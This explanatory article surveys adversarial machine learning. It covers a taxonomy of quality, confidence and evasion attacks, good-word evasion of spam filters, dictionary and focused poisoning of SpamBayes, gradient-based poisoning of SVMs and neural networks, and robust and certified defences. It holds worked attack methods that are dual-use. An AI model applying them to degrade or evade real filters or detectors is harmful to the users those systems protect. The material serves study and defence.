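# Quality, confidence and evasion attacks on machine learning

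## The learned system, the attacker and the three kinds of attack

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems work this way. Anyone who gains from a wrong answer has a reason to tamper with the examples or with the inputs that the finished program receives. Researchers call the study of such tampering adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters with a few careful changes to the content of an email.

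One way to sort the attacks is by the damage they do. A *quality attack* tampers with training so that the resulting model makes more errors overall. A *confidence attack* makes a model less reliable without changing the accuracy its owner checks. An *evasion attack* alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer, or one the attacker chose. Kegelmeyer, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US national security lab, used the three names together in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning* (2017). His definitions differ somewhat from these, and the names never became standard.

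### From examples to a working filter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. To build one, an engineer collects training examples, gives each a label stating the right answer, and turns each example into numbers called features. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's answers fit the labels. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, write this step as

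θ ← train(f, X, y, r)

Here f is the type of model, X the examples, y their labels, r any randomness in the procedure, such as random starting values, and θ the resulting parameters. The procedure usually finds θ by minimising the sum of a loss, which grows as the model's answers move away from the labels, and a term that penalises needlessly complicated models.

Take a spam filter with two features. The first, x1, rises with the words that are common in spam, and x2 rises with the words that are common in legitimate mail. Suppose that training has arrived at the weights 2 and −1. The filter computes the score 2·x1 − x2 and passes it through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

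p(spam) = sigmoid(2·x1 − x2)

A message with features (1.5, 0.5) has a score of 2.5 and a p of 0.924, which is above the cut-off of one half, so it goes to the spam folder. A message at (0, 1) has a score of −1 and a p of 0.269, so it goes to the inbox. The sign of the score determines the label, and its size determines how close p is to 0 or 1.

The value 0.924 is the filter's *confidence score* for that message, which is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For the message at (0, 1), the answer is "legitimate" and the confidence score is 1 − 0.269, or 0.731. A score of 0.924 is reliable only if about 92 in 100 messages with that score are spam. This match between scores and actual frequencies is called calibration.

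Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts correct labels and ignores probabilities. A filter that gives every spam message a p of 0.51 is exactly as accurate on spam as one that gives 0.99. *Training accuracy* is the share of training examples for which the model's label matches the one in the training data. It overstates the model's quality because the model has already been fitted to those examples, and it counts a match as correct even when the label in the data is false. *Clean test accuracy* is the share of correct labels on unaltered examples that were not used in training, and it comes closest to what users will experience.

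Engineers often lack a separate test set they can trust, so they use cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, train on all but one, measure accuracy on the part left out, and repeat this for each part. Testing each example on a model that was not trained on it removes most of the inflation in measured accuracy. But the labels still come from the training data, and several of the attacks on training depend on that.

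If the figure looks good, the owner deploys the filter, which then receives mail from strangers. Kegelmeyer points out that this relies on the assumptions that future inputs will resemble the training examples and that the training labels are true. An attacker can break the first assumption by rewriting an incoming message, or the second, which Kegelmeyer thought people appreciated less, by falsifying labels.

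### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Whether a filter is secure depends on the attacker. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, building on a scheme that Barreno and colleagues began in 2006.

An attacker may aim to breach *integrity*, by getting something past the system while it otherwise works as usual, or *availability*, by making the system useless to the people who depend on it. For example, a spammer who wants an advertisement to reach someone's inbox has an integrity goal, while a saboteur who wants the filter to discard so much legitimate mail that its users switch it off has an availability goal. Attackers may also breach *privacy* by extracting information about the training data or the model, but the three names don't cover these attacks.

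Attackers' goals also differ in how specific they are. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants a particular error, such as letting one fraudulent invoice into one company's inbox. In an *indiscriminate* attack, the attacker wants as many errors as possible, and any error will do. Some authors instead call an attack "targeted" when the wrong answer must be one specific class, and Biggio and Roli warn against confusing the two senses. The confusion is harmless with a spam filter, because a two-class model can misclassify a message in only one way. It matters with a model that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object, because making the model call a panda anything but a panda is much easier than making it call the panda a bus.

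An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows all of these, including the weights 2 and −1 in the example filter. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Biggio and Roli also describe an intermediate gray-box attacker, who typically knows the features and the type of model but has neither the training data nor the parameters. Attackers with partial knowledge have a standard method: they train a substitute model on similar data or on the real model's outputs, use white-box methods to develop an attack against the substitute, and then try that attack on the real model.

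Biggio and Roli doubt that a black-box attacker ever knows nothing about the system. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of which features matter and what sort of mail it was trained on. Suppose that the example filter reports p to anyone who sends a message, and that the attacker can compute the two features. A message at (1, 0) returns 0.881 and a message at (0, 1) returns 0.269. Taking ln(p/(1 − p)) of each undoes the sigmoid and gives the weights, 2 and −1, up to rounding, so two queries are enough to turn the black box into a white one. If the filter reported only the folder, the attacker would need many more queries, and could learn the ratio of the weights but not their size. Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, accordingly advises owners to think carefully before they release anything beyond the classification.

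An attacker's capability depends on which stage they can reach and how much they can change there. Among attackers who act during training, Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish those who can add examples to the training set, those who can modify existing examples, and those who can tamper with the learning algorithm itself. Adding examples can take very little access. A spam filter that learns from its users' "report spam" button, for example, accepts training data from anyone with an account. Any tampering with training data or the training process is called *poisoning*, whatever its purpose. Once the model is in use, an outsider controls only the inputs, and can change those only within limits. A spam message must remain readable, and disguised malicious code must still do its damage.

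In his 2023 slides, Kegelmeyer asks for two further entries, the attacker's costs and strategy, and complains that most of the early work on evasion would not have met this standard. That work assumed an attacker who knew all of a network's parameters and could change any pixel of an image by any amount, as long as no human noticed. As a realistic contrast, he gives Mirsky and colleagues' attack on hospital scans, which aims to have one particular patient falsely diagnosed with lung cancer. The attacker must know what healthy and cancerous scans look like and be able to intercept images inside the hospital's system. The cost of that access is having to plant malware there, which then adds a convincing tumour to the patient's scan.

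Biggio and Roli still have good reason to study the all-knowing attacker, because a white-box attack gives an estimate of the worst that could happen and so measures how fragile the system is. Kegelmeyer's list is a better guide to whether anyone is in a position to exploit that fragility.

### Two questions that separate the three kinds

The following scheme classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker interferes, training or use, and by the property the attack damages. That property can be overall accuracy, reliability even though measured accuracy is unchanged, or the answer to one input.

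| Kind | Stage | What suffers | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality attack | Training | Accuracy overall | Availability poisoning, indiscriminate poisoning |
| Confidence attack | Training or use | Reliability, while the checked accuracy holds | Poisoning, if through training; confidence reduction, if through inputs |
| Evasion attack | Use | The answer to a particular input | Evasion, adversarial examples |

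Kegelmeyer distinguished the attacks by what the defender sees. In his quality attack, the adversary lowers performance *as assessed on the training data*, whether or not performance on test data suffers. The aim may be to make the defender discard a model that works, or waste months trying to improve it. In his confidence attack, performance on test data falls but accuracy on the training data need not, so the defender confidently deploys a bad model. He defined an evasion attack as any attempt to get a specific outcome for specific future inputs, including by manipulating the model during training. A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. It would therefore count as evasion under his definition, although most researchers classify it as poisoning.

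Kegelmeyer illustrated the difference between quality and confidence with an experiment on product inspection data, in which roughly half the items were labeled "pass" and half "fail". The model was a set of decision trees that voted on the answer, each trained on a different random sample of the data. He flipped more and more of the 500 training labels and tracked both the cross-validated accuracy that a defender would see and the accuracy on test data.

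When he flipped labels at random, the trees held up well. Nearly 200 labels had to be false before test accuracy dropped noticeably. The cross-validated figure, however, fell almost in a straight line from the start. A little arithmetic accounts for this. Let a be the model's true accuracy and q the share of flipped labels. The model agrees with a recorded label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped, so the measured accuracy is

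a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

If a is 0.9 and 100 of the 500 labels are flipped (q = 0.2), this comes to 0.74, so a model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only 74% of the time. In Kegelmeyer's terms this is a mild quality attack. The more usual standard is whether the model itself got worse, and by that standard 100 random flips would hardly count as a successful attack, although they would mislead the defender about the model's accuracy.

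With everything else unchanged, he then grouped the training examples into clusters of similar items and flipped all the labels in one cluster before moving on to the next. Test accuracy fell almost in a straight line, while the cross-validated figure stayed roughly flat. With about 100 labels flipped, true accuracy was down to around 60%, but the defender's cross-validated estimate was still around 90%. Voting also stopped helping, and the whole set of trees did essentially no better than an average single tree. The likely reason is that a randomly flipped label disagrees with its neighbours, so cross-validation counts the mismatch as an error. When a whole cluster has the same false label, the model learns that label from some members, predicts it for the members left out, and is marked correct.

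The experiment used one data set and one type of model, and an attacker who can rewrite a fifth of the labels has a great deal of access. Kegelmeyer (2014) himself noted in *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*, a set of slides on the same line of work, that an adversary "must invest to be effective". But the experiment does show that an accuracy check built on the training labels can fail completely and without any sign.

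### Two readings of "confidence", and the standing of the names

When a model's reliability falls but its training accuracy stays the same, an attacker may have tampered with its training in a way that passes the accuracy check, as in the clustered flips. Or the attacker may be leaving the model intact and altering its inputs to shift the confidence scores. For example, a spam message may still land in the spam folder, but with a p barely above one half. Training accuracy then stays the same because the attacker didn't touch the training. The altered inputs harm whatever relies on the scores, such as a rule that sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

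In Kegelmeyer's "confidence attack", the attacker tampers with training, and the confidence is the defender's trust in a bad model. Surveys that use the term "confidence reduction" mean lowering the model's confidence scores. *Attacks, Defenses, And Tools* (Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli, 2022), which draws on a systematic review of papers from 2000 to 2020, lists this as a form of evasion, alongside outright misclassification. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also covers it under evasion attacks. The two kinds of attack call for different defences, inspecting training labels for the first and checking inputs for the second, and neither defence works against the other attack.

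"Evasion" is the only one of the three names in common use. It appears in the title of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), and Fazelnia and colleagues make it one of their three main types, alongside poisoning and "exploratory" attacks that extract private information. "Quality attack" is rare. Kegelmeyer offered the trio as "one possibility" in a field that, in his view, had no broadly adopted way to categorise an adversary's goals. He had described models that wrongly seem useless and models that seem accurate but fail in practice in an undated talk abstract, *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning*, without naming either effect.

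Kegelmeyer had changed the names by July 2018. *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning* sorts attackers' goals into "subvert", "evade" and "reveal", which combines quality and confidence attacks under one heading and adds one for privacy. The 2023 slides add "apply", for the hostile use of machine learning, as in faked video. His Sandia colleague Wendt used evasion, subversion, theft and misuse in a 2022 position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*. Wendt wrote that the terminology was still in flux and that the US standards agency NIST had begun to unify it.

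## 2004 to 2011: spam filters and the first classification of attacks

Naive Bayes was the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and judges a new message by adding up the evidence from its words:

log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word that is more common in spam adds to the sum, a word that is more common in legitimate mail subtracts from it, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as if they occurred independently. A spammer who needs the word "Viagra" can therefore offset it by adding enough words that are more common in legitimate mail.

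### Finding the good words

Paul Graham, an early champion of these filters, argued in December 2002 that the trick would fail because spammers would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work jargon, to outweigh the incriminating ones, and they have no way of knowing these. Graham-Cumming observed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that software companies' opinions of the trick matched what they sold. A company that sold a Bayesian filter said that added words did little, while companies that sold other kinds of filter said that the trick worked.

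At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian filter. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, with no feedback on whether it got through. Only 0.04% of the altered messages did. In the second, he included a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when someone opens the message. He sent 10,000 messages with random words to one user and trained a second Bayesian filter, an early substitute model, on the results. This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical because a mail program that doesn't load remote images prevents this feedback.

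An attacker who already knows the filter's weights has no need for trial and error, and can calculate the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out this calculation as part of a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, because a message that no longer sells anything isn't worth sending. The spammer's problem is to

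minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in log-odds ≥ gap

where the gap is the amount by which the message's log-odds exceed the threshold. If the minimum cost is less than the gain from getting through, the spammer makes the changes, and otherwise sends the message as it is.

In the earlier two-feature filter, the message at (1.5, 0.5) had a score of 2.5 against a threshold of 0. Suppose lowering x1 by one unit takes the spammer 3 units of effort, because it means rewriting the sales pitch, and raising x2 by one unit takes 1. Reaching the threshold takes 3.75 units of effort by lowering x1 alone, or 2.5 by raising x2 alone. The spammer will therefore raise x2 by adding good words, provided getting through is worth more than 2.5 units of effort. With many features that take only fixed values, finding the combination of changes that takes the least effort is hard, but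 Dalvi and colleagues showed that rounding the log-odds makes a close approximation practical.

The defender then responds with a new filter. Because a message that looks innocent may be spam in its easiest disguise, the filter raises the estimated probability of spam for messages that such a disguise would produce. In spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues found that this could work much better than an ordinary filter. They mainly studied a game in which each side moves once, and dealt only briefly with repeated play. A full solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but they judged this intractable to compute in general because the number of possible strategies grows so fast with the number of features.

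Their defence also assumes a spammer who knows the filter completely, always picks the best disguise and doesn't expect the filter to adapt. If the spammer changes nothing, the adapted filter misclassifies some messages that the original got right, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues noted in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called these assumptions unrealistic and measured what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Maximum entropy, better known as logistic regression, fits the word weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both filters to misclassify 10% of legitimate mail and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

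Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words. The best lists came from ranking words by how much more common they were in news articles or newsgroup posts than in spam.

A spammer who can send test messages does even better. Lowd and Meek started with one message that the filter blocked and one that it passed. They changed the passing message, word by word, towards the blocked one until the filter blocked it too. This gave them a message just on the spam side of the boundary. Any dictionary word that got this message past the filter when added to it was a good word. A longer procedure compared the good words with spam words of different strengths to find the most powerful good words. The table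 gives the number of words needed for each method, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam. But a spammer who could send test messages needed only about a third as many words to get spam past it, because it gave some words very large weights. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resisted attack. These results don't fully refute Graham's argument, because Lowd and Meek trained each filter on many people's mail and didn't test filters trained on one person's.

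Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. Under attack with the strongest word lists, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked more than 99.9% less. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. The experiment covered only one round, and the defence depends on owners retraining faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also means that the filter takes some of its training data from spammers.

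### Poisoning SpamBayes

Graham-Cumming describes an early attempt to exploit this. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of blocked mail that really is spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed the idea further using SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers, and the victim always labels the attack emails as spam. Because those labels are correct, the attacker only has to send mail, unlike Kegelmeyer's attacker, who had to falsify labels.

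SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. It moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the most informative scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

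Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each class, and a certain word occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. Its raw score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, s rises to 101/5,101, or about 2%, while h stays at 0.4%, and the raw score rises to 0.83. Under the same attack, the score of a word that occurs in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in another paper called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace the filter's weakness to this difference between rare and common words. The next message will probably contain several rare words, even though any particular one is unlikely to appear, and a single attack email can change the scores of thousands of them.

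In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker fills each email with an entire word list. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet newsgroup posts, which include slang and misspellings. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189, and tested it on held-out messages. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, or 101 emails, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without the filter.

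The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack is much larger when measured in words. At 2% of messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail put together, which ought to make them easier to spot. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 theorem by Kearns and Li, who proved that an attacker who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can, in general, stop a learner from getting its error rate down to ε. For an error rate of 10%, that share is about 9%. An attacker with only 1% pushed SpamBayes past that error rate, which suggests that its scoring rule was more at fault than any general limit on learning.

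The *focused attack* tries to make the filter block one particular email. For example, a contractor might try to suppress a competitor's bid by sending the victim spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a 5,000-message inbox with 20 randomly chosen target emails. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, SpamBayes changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed correctly, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Twenty targets is a small sample, but Barreno and colleagues later averaged results over 200 targets and found an effect comparable to that of the Usenet attack.

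In one defence, Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect email, and rejected the email if including it caused many more errors on a set of test messages. This caught every dictionary-attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages they tried. It could not tell focused-attack emails from ordinary spam, because those emails cause the filter to misclassify a message that hasn't arrived yet. A second defence adjusted the filter's two thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam class, but with 1% of the inbox poisoned, the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure".

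All of these attack emails came from simple word lists. In later work, such as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, researchers computed the most damaging training examples by optimisation.

### Three axes

The SpamBayes experiments grew out of a scheme that the same Berkeley group had published two years earlier. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes. The first, *influence*, separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the finished model. The second, *security violation*, separates integrity attacks from availability attacks. The third, *specificity*, is a continuous range from targeted to indiscriminate attacks.

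The definitions changed slightly. Under the 2006 definition, an availability attack could cause both false negatives (spam that the filter lets through) and false positives (legitimate mail that it blocks). The 2010 version linked availability mainly to false positives. In 2011, Huang and colleagues returned to the broader definition and added *privacy* as a third kind of violation.

The three axes give eight classes if we leave out privacy. The examples here come from the SpamBayes attacks and from scenarios that Barreno and colleagues invented in 2010.

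| | Integrity: spam reaches the inbox | Availability: legitimate mail goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Innocent emails that prepare the filter to accept one planned spam message | Focused attack on a competitor's bid |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Innocent emails that prepare it to accept any of many variants | Dictionary attack |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguising one chosen spam message | Burying one person's inbox in unwanted replies |
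| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Trying many spam messages until one gets through | Burying any of several inboxes in unwanted replies |

In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words can't tell them apart. If the filter trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to accept the spam.

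In one exploratory availability attack, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a large spam campaign, and the victim receives all the bounce messages and angry replies. Legitimate mail gets lost among them, even though the filter has made no mistake, since the replies aren't spam. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on the learning parts of systems, and suspected that an attacker without access to training has easier ways to cause disruption.

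In their 2010 paper the axes also define a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure. An exploratory attacker then chooses how to alter later inputs, and a causative attacker can corrupt the training data as well. Training produces a classifier f, and the players add up

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

over the later inputs x, where y is the true label and C the cost to the defender of giving x the label f(x). Influence determines which moves the attacker has. The other two axes determine which errors are expensive, false negatives or false positives, and whether the cost falls on a few inputs or on many.

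### Where the three kinds fit

A quality attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability, like the dictionary attack. It fits the broad definition of availability better, because it can increase either false positives or false negatives. In 2006, Graham-Cumming tested a quality attack that let more spam through. He fed a filter spam messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word. The filter estimated a word's spam probability by dividing by the total amount of spam, so every extra message weakened the evidence against real spam words. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%, but this took 341,700 extra messages. Under the 2010 definitions, his attack counts as an integrity attack, even though it made the filter less accurate overall.

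An evasion attack is an exploratory attack on integrity, and it may be targeted or indiscriminate. Examples include good-word attacks and the gradient-based attacks that researchers developed from 2013, in which the attacker uses the slope of the model's score to choose each change.

The classification has no cell for confidence attacks. If a spammer only lowers a spam message's p from 0.924 to 0.55, f(x) and the cost don't change, and there is no false negative or false positive. Barreno and colleagues deliberately restricted their 2010 analysis to two classes and left models with numerical outputs to future work, though they acknowledged that SpamBayes has a third label. Nelson and colleagues had to go beyond two classes in their experiments. They separately counted legitimate messages that became "unsure" and considered them nearly as bad as blocked ones, because a filter that is unsure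 about everything saves its user no time.

Confidence attacks through training fit into a cell of the classification, but so do attacks that an owner would experience very differently. Kegelmeyer's clustered and random label flips are both causative and indiscriminate, and both are meant to cause general error, but only the clustered flips got past cross-validation. None of the axes is based on whether the owner's accuracy check would reveal the attack.

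### Axes or a list of names

Three independent two-way distinctions separate attacks into eight classes, compared with three for a list of three names. The word "evasion", for example, doesn't specify whether the spammer needs one particular message to get through or any message will do. This distinction, called specificity, can determine whether a defence works. The SpamBayes defence caught dictionary emails but missed focused ones. The axes also show where few attacks have been found, such as exploratory attacks on availability. NIST's later taxonomy also treats the stage of an attack and the attacker's goal as separate properties.

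Axes can also classify attacks that fit more than one category on a flat list. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at floods of unusual traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic during training so that the detector will later accept a real flood as normal. An attacker who could see the traffic on only one link and raised average traffic by 10% increased the chance of going undetected from 3.67% to 28%. In a slower version, the attacker adds slightly more junk each week as the detector retrains. This is a causative integrity attack, but a flat list could place it under poisoning because of its method or under evasion because of its purpose. Kegelmeyer's definition would put it under evasion.

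A list is easier to extend than a set of axes, however. When Huang and colleagues added privacy to the security-violation axis, they found it so unlike integrity and availability that they discussed it in a separate section. A list only needs another name, so "confidence" can be added beside "quality" and "evasion" without a new axis. A list can also skip combinations that rarely occur. Names based on damage give an owner some idea of what to measure, whether that is the overall error rate, the match between scores and outcomes, or the response to altered inputs. But one attack can fit two names. The dictionary attack pushed some legitimate mail into "spam" and some only as far as "unsure", so it damaged both the accuracy of SpamBayes and the usefulness of its scores.

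## From 2012: attacks that degrade training

The dictionary attack exploited a weakness in one filter's scoring rule. From 2012, researchers looked for quality attacks that would work on many kinds of model. They stopped writing poisoned examples by hand and began to compute the most damaging ones.

### A problem inside a problem

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the attacker's task as two linked problems. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

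choose D_p to maximise L(D_test, θ̂)

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises 𝓛(D_clean ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line describes ordinary training. The victim minimises the training objective 𝓛 to fit the parameters θ̂ to the clean examples D_clean and the poisoned examples D_p, without knowing which are which. In the first line, the attacker chooses D_p to maximise the fitted model's loss L on test examples. This is a bilevel problem, and it is hard because the attacker can influence the model only through its training, so trying each new D_p means retraining the model. An attacker who lacks the victim's test set uses a validation set of similar examples instead.

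A simple spam filter might classify messages by one feature. Its value averages 1 for legitimate messages and 3 for spam, and is normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 0.5. The filter trains on 100 messages of each class and puts its threshold midway between the two class means, at 2. Each mean is two standard deviations from the threshold, so the filter misses 2.3% of spam and blocks 2.3% of legitimate mail.

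The attacker adds ten messages with a value of 12, labelled legitimate. The mean of the legitimate class becomes

(100 × 1 + 10 × 12) / 110 = 2

and the threshold moves from 2.0 to 2.5. The spam mean is now only one standard deviation above it, so the filter misses 15.9% of spam. It blocks almost no legitimate mail, and the average of the two error rates rises from 2.3% to 8.0%. The attacker supplied less than 5% of the training messages.

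To find such values, an attacker can start somewhere plausible and climb. Suppose the ten messages start as copies of typical spam, with a value of 3, but labelled legitimate. The legitimate mean is then 1.18, the threshold is 2.09 and the average error is 2.45%. The attacker needs to know how the error responds if all ten values rise together, and gets this by multiplying two slopes:

- Raising the ten values by one unit raises the legitimate mean by 10/110 and the threshold by half of that, or 1/22.
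- Raising the threshold by one unit would, at the current rate, add 0.076 to the average error through missed spam and remove 0.037 through legitimate mail that now gets through, a net rise of 0.039.

The product is about 0.0018. The attacker changes the values by this slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 500, the values go from 3 to about 3.9, and the error rises to 2.65%. The attacker then recomputes the slopes and takes another step. This example sets no limit on the values. A single message with a value of 102 would do the same damage as ten at 12, and larger values would eventually make the filter miss all spam.

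The same multiplication works for a model with many parameters:

slope of test loss = (change in θ̂ as the poisoned example moves) × (change in test loss as θ̂ moves)

The second factor is easy to compute, but the first is difficult because it describes how the outcome of a whole training run depends on one example.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved this for one popular type of classifier in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest possible margin. Only the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it, determine the boundary. If a poisoned example moves slightly, the same examples usually remain support vectors and the boundary shifts smoothly. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov derived a formula for that shift.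 Their attack copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then moves it in many tiny steps, updating the boundary after each.

They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using pairs such as 7 and 1. Each classifier trained on 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. In their example runs, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of one random image raised it much less. The optimised images also changed in recognisable ways. When the attack started from a 7 falsely labelled 1, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

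One image in a training set of 100 is a large share, and the results varied widely between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged that needing to control the labels is an important practical limit on the attacker. Someone who sends mail to a spam filter can't usually make its users label that mail as legitimate.

Their approach doesn't extend easily to neural networks. The usual way to calculate the first factor uses the fact that the slope of the training objective is zero at the end of training. The slope must still be zero after the poisoned example moves, and this determines how the parameters respond. But the calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 parameters. The method also assumes that training has fully converged, which is rarely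 true of neural networks.

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the matrix with a method they called back-gradient optimisation. They ran a limited number of training steps, between 60 and 200 in most experiments, then worked backwards through them, adding up how much each step had depended on the poisoned example. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so they recomputed each step's parameters from those of the next step by reversing the update.

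One experiment used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words. Each model trained on 100 emails, and the attacker added as many as 20 more. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear models and 25% for a small neural network with ten hidden units. Poison computed against one linear model worked almost equally well on the other and had some effect on the network. Poison computed against the network did much less harm to the linear models. At least on these data, an attacker who has to guess the victim's model would therefore do better to guess a simple one.

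They also attacked a convolutional network, the type then standard for images. It had over 450,000 parameters and was trained on 1,000 images, each showing one of three digits, plus ten poisoned images. Its error rate rose only slightly. In the same test, the attack raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks might be more resilient, but they had tested only one network, with under 1% of its training data poisoned, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

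### Removing outliers

In the one-feature example, the ten messages at 12 are 22 standard deviations from the legitimate mean, and any owner who plotted the data would see them. Suppose the owner discards every message whose value is more than 2 from the true mean of its class. The attacker can then place messages no higher than 3, and the average error stays at 2.45%.

The owner could also use the median, or middle value, of a class instead of its mean. Ten extra messages at the top of the legitimate class shift the median from 1 to about 1.07, whether their value is 12 or 12,000. The threshold moves to 2.03 and the average error barely changes. Statisticians call measures like this robust. But small shifts add up when there are many features. If an attacker shifts the median of each of 5,000 features by 0.07, the centre of the class moves by 0.07 × √5000, or about 5.

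Trying a defence against known attacks says little about the next attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on what any attack could do to an owner who removes outliers and then trains. If the attacker adds a share ε of poisoned examples, the worst possible test loss is at most about

min over θ of [ average clean loss at θ + ε × highest loss at θ of any example that passes the filter ]

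For any fixed θ, the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the permitted point where the loss is highest. An algorithm can find that point, adjust θ to fit it better, and repeat. The lowest value of the bracket across these steps is an upper limit on the damage. The points found also form an attack, and on large data sets its loss on the combined training data comes close to the limit.

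They first gave the owner an unrealistic advantage, a filter based on the true class means. It discarded examples that were too far from the mean of their class, both in plain distance and along the line between the two means. With this filter, no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4% on two image collections, MNIST-1-7 (the digits 1 and 7) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB, a collection of positive and negative reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain tens of thousands of different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so an attacker has much more room to build a harmful example that is no further from the mean than a real review.

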